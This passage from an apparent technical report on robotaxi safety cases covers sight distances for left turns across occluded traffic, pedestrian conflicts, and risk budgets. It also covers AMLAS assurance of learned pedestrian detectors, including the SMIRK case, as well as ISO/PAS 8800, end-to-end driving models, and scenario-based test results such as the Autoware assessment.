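Here v is the speed of the oncoming vehicle, t_clear is the time the robotaxi needs to clear the lane, and t_margin is the spare time the developer adds. For example, if t_clear is 4 seconds and t_margin is 1.5 seconds, d is about 76 metres when the oncoming vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) and about 107 metres at 70 km/h.

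The total of 5.5 seconds matches ordinary road design. The Texas Department of Transportation's *13.5.6 Case F-Left turns from the major road* gives the same gap for a passenger car turning from a standstill across one lane. Each further lane adds half a second, so a second oncoming lane would raise the distance at 50 km/h to 83 metres. An articulated truck needs 7.5 seconds, or 104 metres. The National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025) also multiplies gap time by speed for turns from a minor road. Both documents use the road's design speed, so a junction can meet the rule and still give too little warning of a speeding driver.

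Now suppose that a queue of opposing vehicles, waiting to make their own left turns, limits the view to 60 metres.

| Oncoming speed | Sight distance needed | Time to arrive from 60 m | Time left after a 4-second turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 61 m | 5.4 s | 1.4 s |
| 50 km/h | 76 m | 4.3 s | 0.3 s |
| 70 km/h | 107 m | 3.1 s | None: the car arrives 0.9 s too early |

With this view, the robotaxi has its full margin only against cars travelling at about 39 km/h or less. The sub-claim about seeing oncoming vehicles is therefore false at this junction whenever the queue is there. A longer-range sensor would not change that unless it could see over or through the queue.

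The robotaxi can wait for the queue to clear, or edge forward for a better view, which also brings it closer to the oncoming lane. It could turn faster, but it would have to clear the lane in 2.8 seconds to keep its margin against an oncoming car at 50 km/h, and it would then reach the pedestrian crossing at a higher speed. The developer could instead send the robotaxi by another route at busy times or remove this turn from the ODD.

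A survey can show where the view of oncoming traffic is likely to be blocked. *Chapter 7. Intersections*, from the US Federal Highway Administration, explains that the view depends on whether opposing vehicles are waiting to turn, how large they are, where they stop and how far the two turning lanes are offset from each other. The lane layout can be mapped in advance, but the ADS has to detect waiting vehicles when it reaches the intersection. It also needs to treat road it cannot see differently from road it can see is empty.

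### When a queue hides the oncoming lane

The developer might also rely on the oncoming driver to brake. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (Shetty, Yu and colleagues, 2020) examines how far that would make the turn safe. It assumes that the driverless car perceives everything in view perfectly, but that a queue in the opposing left-turn lane hides the cars going straight on. A lidar (a laser scanner) mounted a foot above the roof of an average saloon car would be about 68 inches from the ground, while the average light pickup is 76 inches tall. Pickups make up about a fifth of the US vehicle market, so they would often block the lidar's view.

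In the worst case, an oncoming car is just out of sight when the robotaxi starts to turn. Given 4-metre lanes and vehicles 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, its driver first sees the robotaxi 12 metres from the area where their paths cross. The driver takes ρ seconds to react and then brakes at a rate a, and can stop in time only if:

v² ≤ 2a(d − vρ)

The analysis uses 12 metres for d and 4 metres per second squared for a. Shetty and colleagues found that with a reaction time of 0.7 seconds, the shortest they considered, the turn was guaranteed to be safe only if oncoming cars travelled at no more than 17 mph (27 km/h). With 2.5 seconds, the longest, the same formula gives a limit of about 14 km/h. The robotaxi could not restore the guarantee with an evasive manoeuvre.

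A 60-metre view creates a much less severe hazard than a 12-metre one. On the same braking assumptions, a driver at 50 km/h needs between 34 and 59 metres to stop, depending on reaction time, and would stop short of the robotaxi. A driver at 70 km/h needs at least 61 metres, even with the fastest reaction, so could not stop in time. The developer could therefore argue that drivers who keep to the limit have room to stop, but not that speeding drivers do. Even within the limit, a car with right of way may have to brake hard for the robotaxi.

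Since a guarantee was not possible, Shetty and colleagues asked whether the car could meet a limit on the probability of a collision. They based the limit on the San Francisco junction with the most crashes of this type, which had ten between 2011 and 2017. They assumed 100 such turns an hour over four busy hours each weekday, which gives about 1.4 collisions per 100,000 turns. They then converted this into a limit on conflicts (situations that end in a crash unless somebody takes evasive action), using an earlier estimate of 1,490 conflicts per collision.

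The robotaxi in this model has no information about how heavy the oncoming traffic is, so it has to estimate this by watching the road. If oncoming cars travel at 25 mph, it would have to detect none for 443 seconds (more than seven minutes) before it could turn, which is far longer than it could reasonably wait.

The 443-second figure is less robust than the 17 mph limit. It assumes the robotaxi arrives with no data on local traffic, although a fleet could have counted cars at the junction for months. It also allows only a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly concluding that traffic is light enough. Allowing a 1 in 20 chance would cut the wait to about 144 seconds, which is still impractical at most junctions. The 17 mph limit needs no traffic estimate because it follows from the geometry, the reaction time and the braking rate.

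Shetty and colleagues conclude that driverless cars need information from outside the vehicle. They calculate that on a 30 mph road, a roadside sensor 56 metres from the crossing point would give even a slow-reacting driver enough time to stop. The safety case would then have to cover the sensor and its radio link, because it would make an assumption about them instead of about hidden traffic.

Better planning software can recover part of the lost time without a roadside sensor. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes a planner that keeps track of where hidden vehicles could be. The planner can rule out a position if a vehicle there would have come into view by now. It prepares one plan for the likely case, in which no vehicle emerges, and a fallback for the worst case. In a simulated scenario with a blocked view, it avoided collisions and was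 less cautious than a planner that ignores what it may see later.

The guarantee applies only if hidden road users obey the rules and the car correctly perceives everything in its line of sight. It does not cover a driver doing 70 km/h on the 50 km/h street. Allowing for such drivers makes the car wait longer, and *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) notes that avoiding every hidden risk in the worst case may not be feasible. The paper's method instead limits the probability of harm, so the developer has to estimate how often hidden vehicles appear and how they behave.

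### What other drivers will do

When the robotaxi sees an oncoming car slow down, the driver is not necessarily giving way, as an example in *DriveFoundry* (2026), a paper on data for training driving models, shows. The driver may be slowing for a queue or to make a turn, and could accelerate again. If the car does turn off, a motorcycle hidden behind it may appear. The prediction tests therefore need to include cases in which the obvious interpretation is wrong, and to check whether the ADS keeps allowing for a second vehicle.

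Recordings of ordinary traffic can supply realistic speeds and gaps. *Analysis of Unprotected Intersection Left-Turn Conflicts based on Naturalistic Driving Data* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) uses nearly 7,000 left turns recorded by oncoming cars and trucks that were driving straight. Most of these oncoming vehicles were travelling at 12 to 20 metres per second (43 to 72 km/h), so a test programme that only covered speeds up to 50 km/h would leave out much of this traffic. With the illustrative 5.5 seconds, these speeds require 66 to 110 metres of sight distance.

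The turning drivers left wider margins in front of trucks than in front of cars, but their margins did not differ significantly between summer and winter. A developer can't infer from these results that the gaps people accepted were safe. About 85 per cent of the turns come from the truck recordings, which involved only about 20 drivers, mostly in Michigan and Ohio, so a developer in Phoenix or London would need local data. A self-driving car can also misjudge a gap that is long enough. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports seven collisions in 273 runs of this turn by the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe.

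No recording contains the worst driver who will ever approach the junction, so developers set limits on the behaviour they design for. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) expresses "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as such limits, including a maximum speed and a minimum braking rate for other road users. If a developer sets the maximum speed at 60 km/h, the required sight distance is 92 metres. A car travelling at 70 km/h is then part of the remaining risk, and the safety case should state how often cars travel that fast on the road.

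The assumed reaction time also needs checking. In on-road experiments from 1998 that FHWA summarises, drivers took 1.1 seconds on average to brake for an unexpected object, and 95 per cent of them responded within 2 seconds. US road designers allow 2.5 seconds when calculating stopping distances. The 17 mph limit is based on 0.7 seconds, which is short by comparison and so favours the robotaxi.

### A pedestrian on the exit crossing

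The five sub-claims need to be tested together, because success on one can cause failure on another.

Suppose the robotaxi accepts a gap of 5.5 seconds in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h. After 2.5 seconds a pedestrian steps onto the exit crossing, and the robotaxi correctly gives way, stopping with its rear still in the oncoming lane. The oncoming car is now 3 seconds, or about 42 metres, away. If its driver brakes at 4 metres per second squared, they have to react within about 1.3 seconds to avoid a crash. The average driver in the experiments would manage this, but one who took 2 seconds to react would need 52 metres to stop. Harder braking might prevent the crash, but the robotaxi can't control how hard the other driver brakes. In San Francisco in 2022, an oncoming car hit a Cruise robotaxi that had braked partway through a left turn.

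Checking that the crossing is empty before starting the turn, as in the specification by Shinde and colleagues, helps but isn't enough. A person hurrying at 2 metres per second covers 8 metres during a 4-second turn, so the ADS also has to predict whether people still on the pavement will cross. The robotaxi can also be required to start only if there is room for all of it to stop between the oncoming lane and the crossing. Many city junctions don't have that space, so there the robotaxi would have to wait until nobody nearby was likely to cross.

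Passing traffic can also hide the crossing. Shetty and colleagues modelled a car that turns at 15 mph (24 km/h) and first detects a pedestrian when it is 4 metres from the pedestrian's path. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the car would still be moving at about 13 km/h when it reached that path. With one inattentive pedestrian a minute, they estimated a 1.25 per cent chance of a conflict that the car could not avoid by either braking or accelerating. This estimate applies only when the view is blocked and the car is too close to stop.

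At 20 km/h the same car could barely stop within 4 metres if it braked immediately. But turning more slowly keeps it in the oncoming lane for longer, and each extra second adds 14 metres to the sight distance it needs when oncoming traffic is travelling at 50 km/h. A turning speed chosen to protect pedestrians can therefore invalidate earlier evidence about gaps in traffic, so the developer has to repeat the gap tests whenever it changes that speed.

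The probabilities are linked too. Suppose a pedestrian forces the robotaxi to stop in one turn in 1,000, and an oncoming car is dangerously close in one turn in 100. If these events were independent, they would coincide once in 100,000 turns. If both happened only in the busiest tenth of turns, they would coincide once in 10,000. In that case, multiplying the two averages would underestimate the risk by a factor of ten. The developer needs records of how often the events occur together, as well as tests that combine them.

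The recovery manoeuvre needs its own hazard analysis. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies STPA to a car that meets a truck blocking the road at a T-junction. Failing to swerve can cause a collision, swerving when there is no hazard can cause a rear-end crash or loss of control, and swerving in the wrong order can put the car in an unsafe lane. For the turn across traffic, the developer has to show when the robotaxi should stop before the oncoming lane, when it should accelerate out of that lane, and what it does when a pedestrian makes accelerating impossible.

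### How often the turn may fail

Nobody can prove that the list of dangerous situations produced by a hazard analysis is complete. *ESPLANADE* (Warg, 2020), the final report of a Swedish research project with Volvo Cars and other companies, proposes starting with the harm instead. The developer sets a "quantitative risk norm", which is the maximum acceptable frequency of outcomes at each level of severity. The developer then sorts all possible incidents into types, such as a collision with a pedestrian, and sets a safety goal for each type. A category for all other incidents makes the classification complete by definition.

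The budget has to be divided among individual manoeuvres before engineers can use it to design the turn. For illustration, suppose it allows one serious injury per 100 million kilometres and the developer assigns a tenth of that, or one per billion kilometres, to turns across traffic. If the robotaxi makes such a turn every 5 kilometres and one collision in ten causes a serious injury, it can have at most one collision per 20 million turns. The limit that Shetty and colleagues derived from San Francisco's worst junction was about one in 70,000, so a turn could meet that limit easily and still collide far too often for the budget.

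*A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren, 2025) builds part of a safety case on such a budget. Its top goal is that the ADS is acceptably safe to operate. Two of the goals below it are that the vehicle meets the budget in operation and that the budget covers every kind of loss that could occur in the ODD. The argument has 20 goals in all. They require the ADS to assess how reliable its own perception is, estimate the probability of each kind of loss, and choose only actions that keep the total within the budget.

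At the example junction, such a system would combine its sensor data with statistics on the traffic it can't see. If drivers often do 70 km/h there and the queue limits the view to 60 metres, the estimated risk exceeds the allowance and the robotaxi waits. On a quiet street with the same view, it might go. This approach is more flexible than a fixed worst-case rule and also accounts for drivers who break the law. Gyllenhammar and colleagues warn that assuming other people will follow the rules can make an ADS unsafe.

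The argument is still only a design for a safety case and contains no evidence. The paper lists open research problems under more than half of the argument's lower-level goals, including how to obtain reliable uncertainty estimates from learned perception. The argument also doesn't remove the problem of completeness. Its category for "other" incidents gives every crash a place in the budget, but the developer still has to estimate how often crashes in that category will happen. The argument's stated assumptions include that the analysis properly considers all statistically relevant adverse events and that its models of other road users' behavior are correct.

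Gyllenhammar and colleagues therefore include a goal to keep collecting data from the road and use it to confirm or reject those models. For example, local drivers might learn that robotaxis always wait, and start speeding up to get through the junction first. The gap measurements from before launch would then no longer describe the traffic, even though the road and the software had not changed.

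## Tests of learned pedestrian detection

A robotaxi has to detect the people on the exit crossing before it can give way to them. It does this with a neural network whose rules nobody can read, so the safety case has to rely on evidence of how engineers specified, trained and tested the network.

A University of York team published a method for producing that evidence, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). As Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe it, the method mainly suits components that engineers train on labelled examples before release. It has six stages, each with its own piece of the argument in Goal Structuring Notation:

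1. Scoping: engineers decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements the component has to meet.
2. Requirements: they translate these into measurable performance and robustness.
3. Data: they specify what the data must contain, then collect separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. Learning: they train candidate models, choose one with the internal test data and record their reasons.
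5. Verification: people independent of the developers test the model on data that the developers have never seen.
6. Deployment: engineers integrate the model into the vehicle and check that the original requirements still hold.

The team may have to return to an earlier stage because of later results. For instance, if the detector fails more often in bright sunlight, the team may need to collect more sunlit images and retrain it.

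The second stage is difficult because a driver understands "notice a pedestrian" without explanation, but for a network somebody has to define it in pixels, metres and frames. Hawkins and colleagues call this difference the "semantic gap". AMLAS assumes that the requirements given to the component are correct, so the vehicle's wider safety case has to support that assumption.

### From stopping at a crossing to counting missed frames

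Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, worked through an earlier version of the method. Their imaginary car drives in Britain in daylight and has to stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. From this they derived three performance requirements for the detector:

- Range: when the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector identifies pedestrians on it or within a metre of it.
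- Missed frames: it misses a pedestrian in no more than one frame in five.
- Position: it places each pedestrian within 50 cm of their true position.

The range comes from the braking distance at 60 km/h. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that the car loses 20 km/h each second and conclude that it needs about 50 metres to stop. At that rate it would stop in three seconds, after 25 metres. It would travel 50 metres in that time if it did not brake at all. The error is on the safe side, since the extra 25 metres leave 1.5 seconds to confirm a detection before braking. An assessor should still ask for a correction, because every later stage relies on this number.

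The limit on missed frames depends on the rest of the system. The camera takes 30 images a second, and the component that receives the detections ignores changes lasting a single frame. With a slower camera or a different receiving component, the same limit could be too loose.

Gauerhof and colleagues then set requirements for the data, which has to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The requirements also cover the labels, which are boxes drawn around pedestrians. If a box cuts off an outstretched arm, a detector could match the label and still misjudge the person's position by more than 50 cm. Each box therefore has to enclose the whole person, but may be no more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that does.

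They checked these requirements against JAAD, a public collection of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe. It lacked ethnic diversity and had no British crossings, fog, running pedestrians, people with disabilities or people carrying umbrellas. Most of the pedestrians were also much closer than 50 metres, so even a high score on JAAD could not show that a detector met the range requirement.

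The detector still performed badly. Its log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over a range of false-alarm settings, was 29 per cent for people more than 50 pixels tall. The rate was 47 per cent for unobstructed people 50 to 75 pixels tall and 8 per cent for those 100 to 200 pixels tall. Distant people look small, so the detector performed worst at the distances where the range requirement applies. Gauerhof and colleagues could not test the limit on missed frames.

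### SMIRK, a published case with its data

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case for its learned component, published with the system's code and data. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a small off-the-shelf network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A second network, the "safety cage", rejects images that differ too much from the training data, so that the car does not brake for objects such as traffic cones.

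The ODD is a rural road in clear daylight with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, AMLAS required 34 items of evidence and supporting documents. The team simulated 4,928 scenarios, using eight different human figures as pedestrians. Three figures appeared in the development data and two in the internal tests. The team kept the other three (a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker) for verification, which was led by engineers from a different company.

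The verification results were:

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues concluded that the component with its cage met every requirement. The last row is doubtful, because the test allowed two or more misses in 3 per cent of sequences, while the written requirement allows them in only 1 per cent, a limit the component exceeded. SMIRK also adopted the five-frame window from the crossing example, but it runs at 10 frames a second instead of 30, so the window covers half a second instead of a sixth.

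The cage solved the problem of false alarms but added 2,762 missed detections, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of the road worker. Each pedestrian figure appears in about a third of the images, so the road worker's miss rate within 50 metres is about 8 per cent, above the 7 per cent limit. The component passes only because the lower miss rates for the woman and the child bring the average down. At close range the road worker was at greater risk than the child, although Borg and colleagues treated children as the most troublesome group and confirmed that the results for children met the limits.

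In the system tests, SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. The road worker appeared in four of these scenarios and in four repeats with slightly different speeds and distances. All eight runs succeeded, which is encouraging, but eight runs are too few to rule out a failure rate of 30 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, even if they were independent.

The 93 per cent limit also has a weak basis. It came from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked in trials that it worked for SMIRK, but they did not derive it from a tolerable rate of injuries.

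### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

Both examples are old for machine learning, and neither shows how well a current robotaxi detects people. They predate ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which ISO published in 2024. That document defines a safety lifecycle for AI components and complements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

Developers first decide where each standard applies. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its models, while ISO 26262 still applies to other parts of the vehicle's electronics. Developers then derive the AI safety requirements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the recommended sources for these, including the requirements allocated to the component, a definition of the inputs it may receive, and weaknesses discovered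 in operation. For example, if robotaxis on the road kept failing to detect people in reflective jackets, that finding would lead to a new requirement.

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) notes that ISO/PAS 8800 specifies what developers must achieve but not how to verify and quantify it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes a more serious criticism, that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the component. The paper argues that nobody has done this for Level 3 systems. Without that conversion, the SMIRK team can prove that its detector meets the borrowed 93 per cent limit but not know how many people would be hurt at that limit.

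The workload is another obstacle. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) points out that few tools manage AMLAS evidence automatically. A developer that retrains its detector every few weeks would have to renew much of the evidence each time.

### Why frame errors do not give the risk per encounter

The safety of a detector that misses 1 per cent of pedestrians in single frames depends on how the misses are distributed, because the car sees each person many times before reaching them.

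*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stationary vehicle. Its tracking software, which remembers objects between frames, loses the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. Suppose the same numbers apply to a pedestrian, so that 14 consecutive misses cause a collision. These three detectors all miss about 1 per cent of pedestrians per frame:

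| How the misses occur | Chance of missing 14 given frames in a row |
|---|---|
| Each frame is independent of the others | 1 in 10²⁸ |
| After one miss, the next frame has a 90% chance of being missed too | About 1 in 390 |
| One pedestrian in 1,000 is missed in every frame, and the rest in 0.9% of frames, independently | About 1 in 1,000 |

The figure in the first row comes from multiplying 0.01 by itself 14 times. It is unrealistic because successive frames show the same person in the same clothes, against the same background and in the same light, so whatever causes the detector to miss the person in one frame will probably do so in the next. With the third detector, a fleet that has to brake for 10,000 pedestrians a day would fail to detect ten of them unless another sensor did.

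*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a self-driving vehicle following another vehicle. Raising the rate at which it detected the vehicle ahead reduced collisions only up to a rate of about 75 per cent. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect on collisions.

SMIRK's safety cage makes long gaps in detection more likely. It follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so after rejecting an object once, it keeps rejecting it even if later images clearly show a person. A wrong rejection in a single frame before the car brakes therefore causes a missed encounter.

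The third detector in the table illustrates failures to detect people whose appearance is rare in the training data, such as wheelchair users, people in costume and people lying in the road. Testing with more frames does little to find these failures. SMIRK's verification set has more than 200,000 images but only three human figures, and its requirements exclude anyone sitting or lying down. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector misses fewer than one wheelchair user in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 independent encounters without a failure. With 200 encounters, the developer could show at best that it misses fewer than about 15 in 1,000.

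Most developers will not record 3,000 wheelchair users on the road, so they have to stage encounters, as Aurora does with people lying down, or generate synthetic ones. The safety case must then also argue that the detector responds to staged or synthetic people much as it would to real ones.

*The missing link* (2021) groups detection errors into patterns and counts only the hazardous ones, which suits a safety argument better than counting errors in single frames. Failing to detect a nearby vehicle may be dangerous, while missing a distant one is often harmless. For the exit crossing, a developer could limit the share of encounters in which the detector loses a pedestrian for more than half a second within 30 metres, and apply that limit separately to each group of people. The tests also need to cover classification. In the 2018 crash in Tempe, according to *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements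 of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022), the sensors detected the pedestrian, but the software never classified the object consistently and so could not predict its path.

### Driving models without a separate detector

All of these tests compare a detector's output with labels. An end-to-end driving model may have no separate detector, because engineers train the whole network to turn sensor data into a path or steering commands. Without one, whatever the model has learned about pedestrians is spread through the network, and engineers have no position estimates to check against a requirement to locate people to within 50 cm.

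When a driving system has no separate pedestrian detector, the developer can still test whether the car stops for people. Each test covers a whole encounter, so nobody has to convert detection errors in individual frames into an estimate of risk. But a correct stop doesn't show whether the car reacted to the pedestrian, the painted stripes or the brake lights of the car ahead. If it reacted to the brake lights, it may not stop when there is no car ahead. Testers could look at a separate detector's output, but without one they have to repeat the scene without the other car, then without the stripes, and so on, to find the cause.

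The British company Wayve builds its system this way. In the Sequoia Capital interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, its chief executive, Alex Kendall, agreed with a description of the system as sensor data in, motion out and a giant neural network in between. He also said that adding data and hoping errors disappear is not enough. Wayve aims for an architecture that stays end to end but meets functional safety requirements and supports a "behavioral safety case".

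Wayve also developed OASISS with the University of Warwick, a framework for checking whether a dataset covers the situations in a vehicle's ODD. It doesn't depend on the design of the driving system, so it can be used to apply much of the data stage of AMLAS to an end-to-end model. It might have revealed, for example, that JAAD lacked fog and British crossings. Good coverage shows only that the model had the chance to learn about those situations, so the behavioural tests are still needed to show that it did.

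Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that engineers can train end to end but that also outputs explicit objects and road features, which Waymo uses for safety checks while the car is driving. Engineers can compare those objects with labels, so much of the AMLAS approach still applies. Waymo (2026) adds that a separate AI-based system monitors every path the driving model proposes.

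The safety case has to address two problems with this design. First, the model passes learned internal signals between its parts as well as explicit objects, so it might list a pedestrian correctly and still plan a path that doesn't account for them. Tests of the object list therefore need to be paired with tests of the path. Second, the monitor is also a learned component, so it needs its own requirements, data and verification. If it learned from the same images as the driving model, both could overlook the same person in a wheelchair, even though Waymo calls the monitor independent. The safety case would have to show which sensors and training data they share, and how often they fail together.

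Waymo is also one of the main critics of pure end-to-end systems. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate and that a car on the road has no refresh button (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo competes with the companies it criticises, but a research survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), reaches a similar view. It finds that public evidence for these models consists mostly of benchmark scores and that formal verification is much less developed. According to the survey, practical systems will probably need a mechanism that monitors or limits the learned planner, similar to Waymo's.

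*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, York's method, as mainly for traditional components such as image classifiers, not generative models. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to models that learn by trial and reward, with the example of a delivery vehicle navigating to a goal. The data and learning stages start to merge in this case, because the reward influences which situations the vehicle explores. To check whether such a model's training had included enough wheelchair users, an assessor would have to examine the reward and the simulator as well as a dataset.

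## Simulation and test-track results

A robotaxi can detect every pedestrian and still brake too late, so the safety case also needs evidence about how the whole vehicle drives. Before launch, much of that evidence comes from scenario-based testing. Engineers define a situation, such as an oncoming car approaching during a left turn, run many versions of it in simulation or on a test track, and count the collisions.

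### How scenario-based testing works

Developers take scenarios from police crash records, recorded driving and lists written by experts. Police records cover the crashes that injure people but contain little about how the vehicles moved beforehand. Recorded driving includes those movements but very few crashes. Experts can add situations that nobody has recorded.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo combines these sources. Its engineers define each scenario by the types of road user, where each one starts and ends, the signals, the road layout and the manoeuvre. They work through the combinations, discard those that cannot lead to a conflict or are outside the ODD, and check the rest against crash databases.

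The engineers then vary details such as the oncoming car's speed, the height of the sun, the steepness of the road and whether a parked van blocks the view. Kusano and colleagues estimate that covering every possible appearance of every object could take hundreds to thousands of times as many scenarios, so Waymo picks representative values. This leaves time to test more kinds of conflict, but a failure that occurs only between two of the chosen values goes unnoticed.

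After running the scenarios, the developer compares the results with an acceptance criterion, such as no collisions, or no more collisions than a reference driver would have. To estimate risk on the road, the developer has to weight each scenario by how often it occurs there.

The weighting of easy and hard scenarios can change the collision rate enormously. Suppose one turn in 100 is fairly hard and one in 1,000 is very hard, and the robotaxi collides in 1 per cent of the fairly hard turns, 10 per cent of the very hard ones and none of the rest. A test with equal numbers of fairly hard and very hard turns would give a collision rate of 5.5 per cent. On the road, the rate would be one collision in 5,000 turns, or 0.02 per cent.

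### The Autoware assessment

The open-source driving software Autoware.Universe failed eight of 14 driving tests and collided in seven of 273 simulated left turns in an assessment by a team led by Henry Liu at the University of Michigan. The team published the results in October 2026 in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. It published an earlier version of the study in May 2025, so the results may not describe the newest software.

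Part I of the study explains how the team chose the test cases. For most of the tests, they calculated how hard the car would have to brake or accelerate to avoid a collision, and compared this with what human drivers did in recorded traffic. They then sorted the cases into five levels of risk, left out the trivial and impossible ones, and sampled the harder ones more densely. In the left-turn test, a case is trivial if the car can resolve it by braking at less than 0.33 metres per second squared, and impossible to resolve by braking if it requires more than 7.06, roughly the limit on a dry road.

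This produced 783 cases across the 14 tests. The team ran each case three times, because the same software can behave differently in identical conditions, and a single collision in any run meant failing that test. Five of the tests bear most closely on turning and on pedestrians:

| Test | Cases | Runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left across an oncoming car | 91 | 273 | 7 (2.6%) |
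| Go straight while an oncoming car turns left in front | 99 | 297 | 165 (55.6%) |
| Turn right while another car goes straight | 37 | 111 | 36 (32.4%) |
| Go straight while a pedestrian uses a crossing | 50 | 150 | 0 |
| Go straight while a pedestrian steps out elsewhere | 33 | 99 | 78 (78.8%) |

In the left-turn test, all seven collisions occurred in cases that began with the vehicles 0.4 to 1.1 seconds from impact. The car was already braking, but at an average of only 1.9 to 2.7 metres per second squared, and it needed 2.1 to 9.4 to avoid a collision. The highest figure exceeds the study's limit for a dry road, so braking alone may not have been enough to prevent every collision.

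In 18 of the runs without a collision, one vehicle entered the shared area less than a second after the other left it, which traffic researchers treat as a serious conflict. In 221 others, the interval was at least five seconds. The software was usually very cautious, and its failures were concentrated in the shortest gaps, which the 2.6 per cent figure alone does not show.

The two pedestrian tests gave opposite results, although the car was travelling at 18 km/h in both. It began to brake 0.6 to 1.5 seconds after a pedestrian started to use a crossing. When the pedestrian stepped out elsewhere, the car began to brake after 1.0 to 3.1 seconds in the runs where the team could measure the delay. In 15 of the 21 runs that ended safely, the car passed before the pedestrian reached its path, and in the other six it gave way.

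Liu and colleagues bypassed the perception software and gave Autoware the exact position of every object, so missed detections cannot explain this difference. The fault must lie in how the software predicts what people will do or plans a response. Because perception was bypassed, the left-turn result doesn't show that the car would detect oncoming vehicles in time. Neither pedestrian test involves a turn, so the clean result at crossings doesn't show that the car would stop for someone on the crossing at the end of a turn.

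### What a pass rate supports

Suppose Autoware had completed all 273 left turns without a collision. The true collision rate for that set of scenarios could still be above zero, and the highest rate consistent with the result at 95 per cent confidence is the value of p for which

(1 − p)²⁷³ = 0.05

This gives p ≈ 1.1 per cent. A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of runs.

Even that is optimistic, because it treats the runs as independent when they were three repeats of each of 91 cases. If repeats of a case always ended the same way, there would be only 91 independent results and the upper limit would be 3.2 per cent. The real repeats were somewhere between fully independent and identical. The seven collisions came from five cases, each of which also had at least one run without a collision. A single run of each case would, on average, have shown a collision in between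 two and three of those five.

These percentages don't measure the risk per turn on the road, because the team chose difficult cases and left out the easy ones that make up most ordinary driving. The test also used a single oncoming car, with no queue of traffic to hide it. To show from collision counts alone that the robotaxi meets the illustrative budget of one collision per 20 million turns, a developer would need about 60 million representative turns without a collision.

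Liu and colleagues aim for 95 per cent confidence with far fewer runs by assuming that a car that passes one case will probably also pass similar cases. They assume a wider range of similar cases around an easy case than around a hard one. In their worked example, they set the chance of a hidden failure in that range to zero, so the 95 per cent depends on the assumption as well as on the runs.

One left-turn case passed twice and then failed, so a pass does not guarantee that the next run of the same case will pass, let alone a run of a similar one. In another test, an oncoming car drifted into Autoware's lane. Of the four cases that began between 2.18 and 2.28 seconds from impact, one ended safely in all three runs and the other three ended in a collision every time. An assessor could reasonably ask for more cases wherever results change this abruptly.

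A separate part of the assessment does estimate a risk per mile. The team ran about 3,500 simulated laps of the university's test facility in traffic that imitates human drivers, including their mistakes. Dangerous events are rare in such traffic, so the simulator makes them more frequent and then corrects for this with a weight:

weight = probability in normal traffic ÷ probability in the test

Importance sampling makes rare hazards more common in a test than in normal traffic, then gives the resulting crashes less weight to compensate. For example, if an oncoming driver runs a red light once in 10,000 encounters in normal traffic but once in ten in the test, any resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimated crash rate is unbiased as long as the model of normal traffic is right.

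Autoware had an estimated three crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate recorded for human drivers in Michigan. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 in the Michigan records. This match is weaker evidence for the simulator's accuracy than it appears, because the method adjusts the drivers' error rates until simulated crashes resemble real ones. Still, only an enormous error in the traffic model could explain a thousandfold difference. If a system performed about as well as human drivers, a much smaller error could reverse the conclusion about which was safer.

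### Waymo's comparison with an attentive driver

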